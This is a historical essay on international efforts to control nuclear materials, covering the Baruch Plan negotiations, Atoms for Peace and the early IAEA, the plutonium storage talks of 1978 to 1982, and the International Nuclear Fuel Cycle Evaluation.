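Under either order, the government that moved second could stop once it had what it wanted. The United States promised to disarm at the end, but by then the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb work, and would have had little means of enforcing that promise. The Soviet order put the ban first, and according to Wu, Soviet representatives themselves recognized that nothing could guarantee a control agreement afterward.

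Neither side would take the risk because of what it stood to lose. As Bush had argued, the United States relied on the bomb to balance the Soviet divisions in Europe. The Soviet Union had no bomb, and keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret gave it some protection from an American atomic attack. A historian whom Wu quotes thought the regime feared above all that foreigners would see how much of its industry it still had to rebuild.

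The United States could have reversed its concession more easily than the Soviet Union. By Goldschmidt's figure, it had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946, and it would still have had the factories to make more. The Soviet Union could not have taken back what foreign surveyors learned on its territory. By this reasoning, it was right to think that the first step in the American plan required a large concession from it. American officials could reply that even a short period without the bomb would be dangerous while Soviet armies stood in Europe, and that they would have no way of knowing what was happening inside the Soviet Union in the meantime.

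The delegates argued over what "destroying" a bomb meant. The Commission's majority wanted to dismantle the mechanism and put the nuclear material to peaceful use. In 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed an amendment that called for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons but left out the material, although the Soviets agreed that nobody should destroy it. The American representative said the real issue was who controlled this material, since it could be used in new bombs. The Soviet representative refused to discuss control separately from destruction, and the group could not agree on a definition of "destruction".

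A treaty might have reduced the problem by pairing small concessions from each side. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the first surveyors entered the Soviet Union. The 1946 report had left the date for ending production open, and American negotiators never proposed a date. They said only that disarmament would come when working controls gave security to all.

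Under Baruch's December text, the UNAEC would supervise the transition and determine when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union would therefore have depended on a majority friendly to the United States to decide when the United States had to disarm. The Soviet objection to abolishing the veto on punishment is better known, but this clause would have affected Soviet security sooner because it would have applied even if nobody broke the treaty.

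### From the first vote to the end of the Commission

In late July 1946 Gromyko told the Commission that his government could not accept the American proposals, "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates turned to technical questions, on which they could still make progress. Their scientific committee reported in the autumn that it had found no reason to think effective control technically impossible. It deliberately did not consider whether control was politically possible. The Soviet member called the technical conclusion hypothetical, because most of the information came from the United States and he considered it incomplete.

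Baruch then pressed for a decision. According to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the Commission voted on 30 December, with the Mexican physicist Manuel Sandoval Vallarta in the chair and Gromyko speaking first. Ten members approved a report based on the American plan, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, attributes the Soviet abstention to the lack of a ban on the bomb in the proposal. But Baruch's text of 5 December did ban making, using and possessing atomic weapons. It made the ban part of the control treaty, while the Soviet Union wanted a separate ban first.

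Baruch resigned soon after the vote. The Security Council could not agree on the report, and in March 1947 it sent the matter back to the Commission. According to the Department of Energy's history, the plan was a dead letter by then. Some American officials, including Oppenheimer, already wanted to break off the talks because they were convinced that the Soviet Union would never give up its secrecy, but consultations with American allies discouraged the idea.

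The US Congress had already passed the Atomic Energy Act in July 1946. It barred the exchange of industrial atomic information with foreign countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The act ended Britain's wartime collaboration with the United States. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to make its own bomb.

Western delegates nevertheless spent much of 1947 working out the majority plan in detail. The agency would hold nuclear materials in trust for the member states and set quotas for mining and for later steps of the fuel cycle. It would have wide rights to search for secret plants, though in some cases its inspectors would first need a warrant from a domestic or international court. Goldschmidt recalled that the Western experts had come to believe firmly in international ownership, while most of their governments still needed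 convincing.

#### The Soviet proposals of June 1947

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko proposed his own control plan. All nuclear plants would stay in national hands. An International Control Commission with the same membership as the UNAEC would periodically inspect mines and plants, check their accounts, weigh and analyse materials, and question governments. It could carry out special investigations if it suspected a violation. It could only recommend penalties for violators to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. A separate convention would set up this system in accordance with the earlier ban on weapons.

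The day after, Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in France that the Soviet plan was a new concession. He later compared it to the NPT, although the Soviet plan was more equal because it would have let no member keep the bomb.

The majority found the inspections in the Soviet plan too weak. Soviet delegates accepted periodic visits but refused to let inspectors live permanently in the countries they inspected. The majority also complained that the plan "virtually ignored" undeclared plants. This complaint was too harsh, since the written text provided for special investigations, but the concern behind it was justified. Undeclared plants later became the main weakness of the IAEA's inspections, and the Soviet Union of 1947 was far harder for foreigners to enter than most states the IAEA now inspects.

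The Soviet Union complained in turn that the Americans had changed their argument. According to a 1949 New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet complaint was that the United States had insisted on inspection until the Soviet Union offered it, and then found that inspection was not so important. The charge was unfair to the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which had never relied on inspection, but fairer to Hancock and others on Baruch's team.

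#### Deadlock

Gromyko rejected the majority's detailed plan on 29 August 1947 as an extension of the American programme and a threat to national sovereignty, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *RUSSIA REJECTS ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL PLAN* (1947). In September the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to one, with the Soviet Union this time voting against. The Security Council, occupied with Palestine and Kashmir, never took up the plan.

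In May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the Commission reported an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's work. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. Soviet instructions to the delegation that November dismissed production quotas as useless without a ban on the weapons, according to the document collection in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

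The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The test ended the American monopoly, which both proposed orders of disarmament had started from. In November the General Assembly suspended the talks. It dissolved the UNAEC in January 1952 and gave its work to a new commission responsible for both atomic and conventional disarmament.

### What the Soviet government wanted

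Documents from Stalin's files give some evidence of what he and his ministers said in private. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), the historian David Holloway discusses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, mostly from late 1946. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The first Soviet reactor started up on 24 December 1946, six days before the Commission voted.

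The documents also show why the Soviet position on inspection changed. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the delegation, warned Molotov that the country was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for omitting control, and suggested adding a permanent inspection system under the Security Council. Stalin approved the suggestion two days later. In these exchanges, the Soviet leaders discussed inspection mainly as a way to strengthen their position in the debate.

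Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov took the talks seriously as diplomacy but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. In a speech on 29 October, Molotov called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving that monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

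Gromyko's recollection is only one man's judgment of what Stalin would have done. The bomb programme is stronger evidence because it dates from the time. It does not quite prove that Stalin would have refused every offer, since a government without a bomb had good reason to start work on one whether or not it hoped for a treaty. But it does show that the Soviet Union would have had to abandon a bomb it was already building and, under the American order of steps, to do so while the United States still had its own.

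Soviet objections to foreign control also went beyond atomic weapons. In 1947 Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead to interference in each state's own affairs. An agency that set quotas and ran power plants would have had a say in the Soviet planned economy, and most of its members would probably have sided with the United States.

### Whether the American offer was serious

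People who doubt the offer often cite a July 1946 letter to Baruch in which Truman wrote that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. According to an account published by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman "wasn't really on board" with giving up the stockpile. The New Zealand paper records the Soviet view that the plan "postponed everything essential". Baruch knew before he spoke that his penalties might conflict with the veto. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from about six bombs to about two dozen by mid-1948.

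There is also evidence that the American offer was sincere. Truman's letter was blunter than Baruch's speech, but it set the same condition, so it does not show that he secretly opposed the plan. Despite its secrecy provisions, the Atomic Energy Act provided that an international agreement would override any conflicting terms in the Act. The United States was also offering to put its own enrichment plants and reactors under an international body, which would have ended its independent control of an industry that no other country had. As Goldschmidt pointed out, the United States had too few bombs to hide a significant number, so other states could have checked whether it had kept its word.

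The American offer was probably sincere, but its terms protected the United States from nearly all the early risk. Truman wanted to be sure that nobody else could arm, and no inspection system could have given him complete certainty. As long as the Americans and their allies decided how much certainty was enough, they could put off disarming without breaking any promise. The Soviet Union could find this unacceptable even if it believed Truman was sincere.

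### Whether the original report could have succeeded

Baruch's amendments were partly to blame for the failure. Goldschmidt called the veto clause, which Baruch had added himself, the part of the plan most unacceptable to the Soviet Union. Without it, the United States would have presented a proposal with no provisions on punishment and most of the timetable left open. Soviet diplomats would have found it harder to explain a refusal, and the Commission might have spent its first months on inspection and stages.

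But most of what the Soviet Union rejected was already in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which called for international ownership and early control of raw materials and set no date for American disarmament. When Gromyko attacked the plan in 1947, he objected to foreign ownership and management at least as strongly as to the loss of the veto. Negotiations over the unamended report would probably have been longer and more polite, but with the same result.

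The best argument against that conclusion is that the United States never offered the concession most likely to test Soviet intentions. Under the original report, it could have proposed to stop making bombs as soon as the Authority began its survey, while keeping the few it had until controls were working. That would have weakened it somewhat militarily but preserved its deterrent. Stalin might well have refused, given the programme he had started in 1945.

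## Pooling fissile material under Atoms for Peace

By the end of 1952 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had atomic bombs, and none of them was going to hand its plants to an international authority. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower made a much less ambitious proposal to the UN General Assembly, under which the nuclear powers would keep their plants and give some of the output to a new agency. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) asked them to start making joint contributions of natural uranium and fissile material (uranium-235 or plutonium) from their stockpiles, "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence". The agency would store and guard the material, then allocate it for medicine, agriculture and especially electricity in countries short of power. Eisenhower left the ratio of contributions to private talks with the Soviet Union and others. His only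 comment on protecting the stock was that scientists would find ways to make it "essentially immune to surprise seizure".

### Disarmament by deposit

The speech is now remembered mainly for promoting civilian nuclear power, but the pool was also meant to slow the arms race. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and then worked there for more than twenty years, wrote in *Looking back* (1987) that the agency was to draw down American and Soviet stocks until neither country had enough material for a surprise knock-out blow. In time both would also stop producing new material, and the agency would monitor the freeze.

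The proposal was attractive because countries could start contributing material without the worldwide inspection over which earlier talks had failed, since an agency can weigh what it receives without entering anyone's territory. Small, matched deposits would also have eased the problem of who goes first, which had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

A deposit in the pool would show only how much material a country had given up. A government could hand over a hundred kilograms and produce two hundred more in the same year. For stocks to shrink, deposits had to exceed production or production had to stop, and checking that it had stopped would have required inspectors at enrichment plants and reactors. The plan therefore postponed the argument over inspection. Equal contributions would also have taken a much larger share of the Soviet stockpile. According to Fischer's *History of the International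 Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), the United States had about 1,200 warheads in 1952 and the Soviet Union about 50.

The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235 in July 1955, as low-enriched uranium. In October 1956 the United States offered 5,000 kilograms and promised to match whatever other countries gave before July 1960. Britain offered 20 kilograms. Even without the matching, the American share of these pledges was nearly 99 per cent.

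Production of bomb material was secret, but the growth of the arsenals gives a rough idea of its scale. By Fischer's figures, the American arsenal reached 18,700 warheads in 1960 and the Soviet arsenal 1,700. Divided among the warheads each country added after 1952, the American pledge comes to less than 300 grams of uranium-235 per warhead and the Soviet pledge to about 30 grams. A simple uranium bomb needs tens of kilograms. The comparison is crude, but adjusting for its flaws would not close the gap. Many warheads used plutonium, and most of the uranium the United States pledged would probably have been low-enriched, though making low-enriched uranium still takes up enrichment capacity that could have gone into weapons.

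Eisenhower had said that the first contributions would be small, so the pledges should be judged by whether they would grow. Neither government had any reason to increase them. Fischer calls the idea a "technical fix" that could not work until both powers had decided to shrink their arsenals. The Soviet Union had little material and would not part with much of it. Within a decade, a shortage of highly enriched uranium no longer limited the arms race, and modest contributions would have made no military difference to either side.

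### From custodian to broker

The first Soviet reaction was dismissive. Moscow wanted a complete ban on nuclear weapons first, as it had in 1946. It also pointed out, in a note of January 1954, that peaceful nuclear activities could themselves produce material for bombs, so promoting them around the world might intensify the arms race. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, made the same point to John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State. Dulles was doubtful, and Gerard Smith, an American official, had to explain to him that Molotov was better informed. When the Soviets asked how the United States meant to stop the material from spreading, Smith and his colleagues could answer only that "ways could be found".

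The objection was convenient for a government that did not want to contribute, but it was correct, because reactors supplied for peaceful use would also make plutonium.

Without the Soviet Union, a pool would have drawn down American stocks alone. In November 1954 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that the agency might do better to act as a clearing house, passing requests for material to suppliers, than to hold the material itself. Early in 1955 the United States began drafting a statute with Britain, France and the uranium producers Australia, Belgium, Canada, Portugal and South Africa. Their draft described something like a trading company, which would buy and resell nuclear fuel and equipment and inspect what it had supplied.

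The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, when it made its pledge of 50 kilograms, and the United States moved partly back towards the idea of a bank. Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India also joined, and the enlarged group of twelve wrote most of the present statute in eight weeks in early 1956. A conference in New York approved the statute that October, and the IAEA came into being on 29 July 1957.

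The IAEA Statute still contains provisions for the Agency to act as a bank for fissile material. The Agency may not refuse fissile material that a member makes available. It must store and protect what it receives, and it was supposed to acquire storage facilities as soon as practicable. One argument for putting the headquarters in Vienna was that an agency holding large amounts of fissile material should be on neutral ground between East and West. The headquarters occupied the Grand Hotel on Vienna's Ringstrasse for roughly the Agency's first twenty years.

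A practical weakness in the drafting was that a member only had to tell the Agency how much material it was prepared to provide, and could keep the material until the Agency asked for delivery. A pledge therefore took nothing out of national stocks, and the Agency had little reason to ask for material unless somebody wanted to use it.

#### Article XII.A.5

Another clause, Article XII.A.5, deals with plutonium made in civilian reactors. It applies where the IAEA has assisted a project or agreed to safeguard it. The Agency can approve the means of reprocessing, to ensure that it does not lend itself to diversion. The state may then use the plutonium under safeguards, for research or in reactors it is running or building. The Agency can require the state to deposit any excess "in order to prevent stockpiling", as quoted in *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage*. It must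 return the deposit promptly when the state requests it for those same uses.

Eisenhower had wanted the nuclear powers to contribute material from their military stocks to the pool, whereas this clause would collect it from countries that had accepted help or inspection. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's delegation, objected that it would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the IAEA's Board of Governors, dominate the states that received assistance. Several developing countries likened the draft's safeguards to neo-colonialism. The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise, and the power to require deposits survived, but the clause left room for argument over who decides how much plutonium a country needs. A few months later, the treaty that founded Euratom, the European atomic energy community, gave that body a similar power to require deposits.

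### Why the pool stayed almost empty

Governments that wanted nuclear material could get it elsewhere. The US Congress relaxed its secrecy law in 1954, and in May 1955 the United States signed its first agreement under the new act, with Turkey. By the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries. The Soviet Union had 26 by 1968. Both countries used research reactors to win friends. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviets were first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle".

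A pool would have earned supplier countries little credit, since their uranium would have arrived from an international agency. It would also have prevented them from choosing their customers. Many members of Congress wanted to decide who received American material and to keep it away from the Soviet Union and its allies, all of whom could have applied to the IAEA for it. Direct agreements also let the United States use its own inspectors. The Soviet Union required its customers to promise peaceful use and to return their spent fuel, but did not ask for inspections.

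Western Europe might have been the Agency's best market. In 1957 an expert committee set a target of 15,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1967 for the six founding members of Euratom. But in August 1958 Congress approved a programme to supply them with enriched fuel directly, with Euratom carrying out the inspections.

Little demand was left over. Nuclear power did not become economic until the 1960s, although Eisenhower had told the General Assembly that the capability for it was "already proved". By 1957 there was a glut of uranium and other nuclear material. Fischer doubts that the Agency would have found many customers even with a full store.

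The IAEA approved many projects, but few involved significant quantities of nuclear material. The largest supplied power reactors and their fuel to Mexico and Yugoslavia. In 1968 the IAEA also arranged the supply of enriched uranium for some of the fuel rods in a Pakistani reactor. Mexico and Yugoslavia went through the IAEA because, for political reasons, they did not want to be seen buying directly from the real supplier. Their fuel travelled straight from the manufacturer, and Fischer describes the IAEA's part as purely formal. Other buyers found a commercial contract simpler and no more expensive. The IAEA acquired a fuel bank half a century later, for a different purpose.

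### Did the programme help to spread the bomb?

The British writer Leonard Beaton remarked in 1966 that only a social psychologist could explain why countries with such terrible weapons would spread the industry needed to make them. A good deal of evidence supports this criticism. In August 1955, some 1,500 delegates exchanged over a thousand papers at a UN conference in Geneva that the United States had proposed. France published its method of reprocessing spent fuel, until then a closely guarded secret, and only enrichment and bomb construction stayed classified. The United States later supplied a South African research reactor with fuel enriched to 90 per cent, about the level used in weapons. India built the device it tested in 1974 with help that foreign governments had given to its ostensibly civilian programme, as Lawrence Scheinman notes in the Arms Control Association's *Equal Opportunity*.

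American officials saw the danger at the time. While preparing for the 1956 conference, the US Atomic Energy Commission was not sure that effective inspection was possible. One task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. Officials also considered adding radioactive tracers to nuclear material to make it easier to track, but this proved impractical. John Hall, who ran the commission's international division, asked whether the United States should abandon the whole policy and concluded that it should not. He argued that pulling out would not prevent proliferation and would leave the market to suppliers who worried about it less.

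Fischer similarly argues that the spread of the technology could be slowed but not stopped, so the choice was whether it spread with controls or without them. The history before 1953 partly supports him. Norway and the Netherlands had been running a joint reactor since 1951, though neither had taken part in the wartime bomb project. The most flagrant later case also fell outside the programme. After the Suez crisis of 1956, France decided to give Israel a reactor and reprocessing technology to help it get a bomb.

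The reply is weaker on timing, because the United States had signed dozens of agreements before the IAEA had a working safeguards system. The Agency carried out its first inspection only in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. American inspectors covered part of the period before then, but nobody was inspecting Soviet exports. In 1956 India, with some French support, had argued against safeguards on natural uranium, the fuel it planned to use in its CIRUS reactor.

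The programme probably gave several countries trained staff and working reactors some years earlier than they would otherwise have had them. In exchange, it established that a country buying nuclear equipment should expect inspectors, which no government could take for granted in 1953. This was partly luck. At the 1956 conference Thailand, evidently prompted by the United States, proposed letting any state ask the IAEA to inspect that state's own activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government requesting safeguards on itself. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the NPT.

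The programme also changed governments' priorities. Yudin (2009), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, observes that after Atoms for Peace they concentrated on promises and verification and paid less attention to arrangements for limiting who had the plants. By the mid-1970s some governments regretted this change.

### The plutonium storage talks of 1978 to 1982

India's test came when governments expected nuclear power to expand greatly after the 1973 oil crisis. In 1977 the IAEA thought the surplus of separated plutonium would probably grow steadily for the rest of the century. Its secretariat had set up a small working group in June 1976 to study the unused power in Article XII.A.5. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the group's provisional view was that using this power seemed worth considering. In December 1978 the Director General convened an expert group, drawn from most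 of the countries with advanced nuclear programmes, to design a scheme for International Plutonium Storage.

This was a narrower idea than Eisenhower's. It covered only civilian plutonium, and states would still own what they deposited. The experts' final report of November 1982, part of which the IAEA reprinted in 2005, rejected building special stores as impractical and too expensive. Instead, the IAEA would designate stores at reprocessing plants and mixed-oxide fuel plants, where the plutonium would be anyway, and supervise everything that went in or out. This would minimise transport but leave the plutonium in the host state, which could still seize it. According to Hansard's *plutonium storage*, an energy minister told Parliament in March 1982 that Britain expected to store only plutonium from its own reprocessing plants.

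For three years the group worked on a single set of rules, later called Alternative A. A state would register all its separated plutonium under safeguards and identify the owner. If it wanted to use some immediately, it would file a statement of use saying how much it needed and for what. It would deposit the rest, apart from a limited working quantity. To get plutonium back, it would file another statement, and the IAEA would release the material promptly if satisfied that the use was peaceful and under safeguards, and that the state was not building up a stock. Inspectors would then track the plutonium until it went into a reactor.

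In early 1982 a group of developing countries proposed looser rules, and three other countries responded with stricter ones, according to *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983). Turrentine, of the US arms control agency, wrote in *International Plutonium Storage* (1983) that some participants "broke ranks".

| | Alternative A (original) | Alternative B (looser) | Alternative C (stricter) |
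|---|---|---|---|
| What a state registers | All its separated plutonium under safeguards | Only what it declares to be excess | All its separated plutonium for peaceful purposes |
| What it must show to get plutonium back | That the use is peaceful, safeguarded and will not lead to stockpiling | The quantity, form, date and place of use | The same as under A, and that the use is not explosive; the IAEA assesses this beforehand |
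| Who limits stocks at fuel factories | The operator and the IAEA together | The owner state, which notifies the IAEA | The operator and the IAEA, with review by an advisory body of member states |
| When the scheme stops tracking it | When it goes into a reactor | When the IAEA returns it, though ordinary safeguards continue | Only when safeguards end |

The extra condition in Alternative C was aimed at a real loophole, because India had described its 1974 test as a peaceful nuclear explosion.

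The experts said that the three versions had much in common in practice and that any of them could have worked alongside existing safeguards. They disagreed over how much authority the IAEA should have over its members, much as Bhabha and the Americans had in 1956. If the owner decided what was excess, as under Alternative B, the IAEA's power to require deposits would mean very little, because a government could keep a large stock at home by planning enough reactors to use it. If the IAEA decided, its officials could hold up the fuel for a country's power stations. Under Alternative C, a request would stop if the state failed to supply information the IAEA wanted.

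The group had also set itself conflicting aims. The scheme was supposed to help prevent proliferation, make it easier to use plutonium as fuel, treat all states alike and avoid interfering with national energy programmes. Alternative B came closest to meeting the last aim, but it would have added little to ordinary safeguards beyond custody of whatever plutonium the owners chose to hand over. Under Alternative A, the IAEA would have learned who owned the plutonium and what they meant to do with it. That might have exposed a country separating far more than it could use, but a government with a plausible reactor programme could still have taken its plutonium back and then expelled the inspectors.

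The experts sent all three versions to the Board of Governors without recommending any of them, and the scheme went no further. Yudin partly attributes the failure of this and similar projects to Cold War tensions and disagreement over what states should have to promise to take part. Countries that planned to use plutonium as fuel also wanted different things from those that did not. The slowdown in reactor building after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and later Chernobyl then made the problem seem less urgent. Meanwhile, the main exporters had agreed to restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They did not need the buyers' consent, and some buyers resented the group as a cartel.

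## Looking for a technical answer in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation

The plutonium storage talks dealt with already separated plutonium. Two other studies of the 1970s examined where states should separate it and whether they needed to. Governments planning new reactors after the oil crisis feared that uranium would run short, so they wanted to recover the plutonium in spent fuel and use it, eventually in fast breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. India's 1974 nuclear test made that prospect look dangerous. In 1977 the new American president, Jimmy Carter, put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and asked other governments to help look for safer fuel cycles. If a safe one existed, states would have much less need to share plants.

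### The regional centres study

Before Carter took office, the IAEA had begun to study whether neighbouring states could reprocess spent fuel together. NPT members had declared in 1975 that regional or multinational centres might be a good way to meet the needs of many states, and the IAEA worked on the idea from 1975 to 1977. Partners would jointly own a site that stored spent fuel, reprocessed it, made the plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel and dealt with the waste. The IAEA team modelled the cost of each step and of transport between steps.

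The economic argument was that most countries that might need reprocessing would not have enough spent fuel to fill a plant of their own. A reprocessing plant is expensive to build however little fuel it handles, and commercial plants handle hundreds of tonnes a year. The IAEA explained at the time that a country with a few reactors would have to store its spent fuel until it had accumulated enough to keep a plant busy. The study team counted 15 countries outside the centrally planned economies that might need reprocessing in 1976 and expected 46 by 1990. Only six of the 46 would produce more than 500 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and 21 would produce less than 50.

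Economies of scale make one joint reprocessing plant cheaper than several national ones, but that does not mean any country needs to reprocess. The Savannah River Laboratory, which worked for the US government, calculated that recycling uranium and plutonium in ordinary reactors would save about $12 billion by 2000. This was only about 1.3 per cent of the cost of generating the electricity, so a country that stored its spent fuel instead would have given up little.

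The study team doubted that storage would solve the problem, because a state could build a small reprocessing plant from published information and extract the plutonium later. It also expected commercial suppliers to delay building new plants until they were sure of steady demand. Countries with spent fuel piling up might then build their own, and a share in a centre would give them less reason to do so. The agreement setting up a centre could also limit what the partners did at home.

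The IAEA suggested that interested governments start with a statement of intent and refrain from building competing national plants while they studied a specific project. They would then make tentative commitments on the site, their investment and how much they would use the centre before negotiating a treaty. Alternatively, a state could open an existing national plant to partners.

The team judged the scheme technically sound but identified three problems. Partners might learn how to reprocess and use the knowledge at home. The centre would collect plutonium from several countries, and the partners would have to agree with the host on how to guard it on site and in transit. The host might also obstruct the centre, for example by refusing to let fuel leave. These problems came from sharing the plant, so making it larger or more efficient would not solve them. No group of states went on to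 build a centre.

### How the Evaluation worked

Carter proposed the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) in April 1977, and the leaders of the main Western economies accepted it "in principle" in May. Forty countries met in Washington that October to organize it. By the end, 66 countries and five international organizations had taken part, according to *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* by Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions. The countries included the Soviet Union and several states outside the NPT, such as India, Pakistan, Israel, Argentina and Brazil.

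The organizers set up eight working groups. Each was chaired by countries that had volunteered for the job.

| Working group | Chairs |
|---|---|
| 1. Fuel and heavy water | Canada, Egypt, India |
| 2. Enrichment | France, West Germany, Iran |
| 3. Long-term supply | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| 4. Reprocessing and plutonium | Japan, United Kingdom |
| 5. Fast breeders | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
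| 6. Spent fuel | Argentina, Spain |
| 7. Waste | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| 8. Advanced fuel cycles and reactors | South Korea, Romania, United States |

The chairs also formed a coordinating committee under Abram Chayes, an American. Skjoldebrand counted 134 working group meetings, but Donnelly (1980), in *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy*, counted 61, with 519 experts from 46 countries.

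The participants agreed in Washington that the evaluation would be "a technical and analytical study and not a negotiation". Governments would receive the results but would not have to follow them. According to the Commission of the European Communities' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980), they also agreed to respect each country's choices and to proceed "without jeopardizing their respective fuel cycle policies". These terms made it easier for countries committed to plutonium to join a study proposed by a government that opposed its use, and also meant that no country had to stop building during the study.

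The working groups submitted their reports to the final conference in Vienna in February 1980 without dissenting opinions. The conference added that this did not mean every member agreed with every word.

### Why no fuel cycle was safe enough

The working groups examined about ten ways of making civilian nuclear material harder to misuse. *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980), a memorandum for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists them and reports the experts' conclusion that they would greatly reduce the risk of theft but do only a little to stop governments from acquiring weapons. For five of the measures, the last column of the table gives a simple way for a government to get around each one.

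| Measure | How it works | What a government with the plant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Co-processing | Operators keep the plutonium mixed with uranium | Separate the two chemically |
| Spiking | Operators add highly radioactive material, so that nobody can handle the fuel without shielding | Use the shielding it already has |
| Partial processing | Operators leave some of the radioactive waste in the recovered fuel | Finish the separation |
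| Pre-irradiation | Operators irradiate new fuel before sending it out | Reprocess it like spent fuel |
| Co-location | Reprocessing and fuel manufacture share a site, so that pure plutonium does not travel | Take the plutonium inside the site |

A thief would need heavy equipment to defeat most of these measures, but a government that reprocesses already has that equipment. The consultants of 1946 had run into the same difficulty with denaturing. One measure on the list, supplying research reactors with less enriched uranium, was more useful against governments because it would keep weapon-usable fuel out of countries that had no plant to enrich the uranium further.

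According to a 2005 summary by the IAEA's experts, INFCE's general conclusion was that no fuel cycle was inherently better than another for non-proliferation. Technical measures could make misuse harder but could not make up for weaknesses in treaties, safeguards and other institutions. The Commission of the European Communities similarly concluded that a government's decision to build a bomb was political, and that civilian nuclear power was neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to carry it out.

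Views on whether a fuel cycle was inherently resistant to proliferation depended on the period considered. The working groups agreed that ordinary reactors could be adequately resistant in the short and medium term if operators used the fuel once and did not reprocess it, provided that safeguards covered enrichment, fuel manufacture and storage. The group on fast breeders argued that in the long term even this "once-through" cycle was no safer than the breeder cycle. Spent fuel loses its protective radioactivity only over decades, however, whereas a country that runs breeders must handle separated plutonium from the start. A parallel study by the US Department of Energy concluded that the once-through cycle was more resistant than any cycle using pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The American conclusion was more useful to governments making decisions in 1980, though it did not show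 that the once-through cycle would stay safe indefinitely.

The experts also disagreed about plutonium from commercial reactors. They called it an unattractive route to a weapon compared with plutonium made specifically for weapons. Hanrahan pointed out that the US government had declared that commercial reactor plutonium could be used in weapons, and that no other nuclear-weapon state had challenged this declaration.

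The evaluation gave enrichment less attention. According to Hanrahan's summary, it judged that converting a plant from producing low-enriched uranium to producing highly enriched uranium would be extremely difficult. That was reasonable for the large diffusion plants of the time, but it applies poorly to centrifuges.

### Joint plants and plutonium storage

Since technology could not solve the problem, the working groups turned to institutional measures. They thought joint plants and international storage could do more than changes to the fuel, and they generally supported a gradual move towards multinational ventures, though with many conditions.

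- The enrichment group wanted few plants, with new ones built only when the market needed them. Joint ownership could help to keep the number down but would make management more complicated.
- The reprocessing group expected countries with large national plants to sell services to others first. As the customers' own programmes grew, they might build plants too, and regional centres could eventually follow.
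- The breeder group thought a joint plant would be easier to inspect and harder to misuse. It also warned that partners would learn sensitive technology and that security would be hard to coordinate with the host. It preferred to put reprocessing and fuel manufacture on one site and leave the reactors elsewhere.
- The spent fuel group expected national stores to be the most realistic solution for the near future and wondered how many countries would offer sites for shared ones.

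The reprocessing group's plan would have let national plants spread before governments tried to combine them, by which time each owner would have had an industry to protect. The group also discussed an International Nuclear Fuel Authority but found little sign that anyone wanted its services. It was more positive about the plutonium storage scheme then under discussion at the IAEA. Separated plutonium already existed, so storage would be useful even if most countries decided not to reprocess.

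After more than two years of work, the experts concluded that institutions were more important than technology. Any joint plant would need rules on membership, financing, voting, access and disputes, and some protection against interference by the host country. The experts left these questions, the hardest ones, to governments because they considered them political and therefore outside their terms of reference.

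### The forecasts

INFCE's forecasts made the need for such institutions look urgent. Based partly on governments' own estimates, they put nuclear capacity outside the communist countries at 850 to 1,200 gigawatts in 2000, while the US Department of Energy expected 550 to 750. The whole world had only 377 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to Modern Power Systems' *IAEA raises nuclear growth projections*. INFCE's low forecast had the non-communist countries alone reaching about that level in 1990.

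The error made the case for plutonium look stronger than it was. The experts thought annual uranium demand could reach 117,000 to 208,000 short tons of uranium oxide by 2000, while production might peak at around 150,000 in the 1990s. A shortage would have raised the price of uranium and made plutonium worth recovering. With far fewer reactors than forecast, most countries had little reason to recover it. INFCE expected plants to be able to reprocess 9,000 to 10,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year by 2000. In *New Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, Rauf put capacity around 2010 at only about 5,000 tonnes a year and expected even that to exceed demand until plutonium became more economical.

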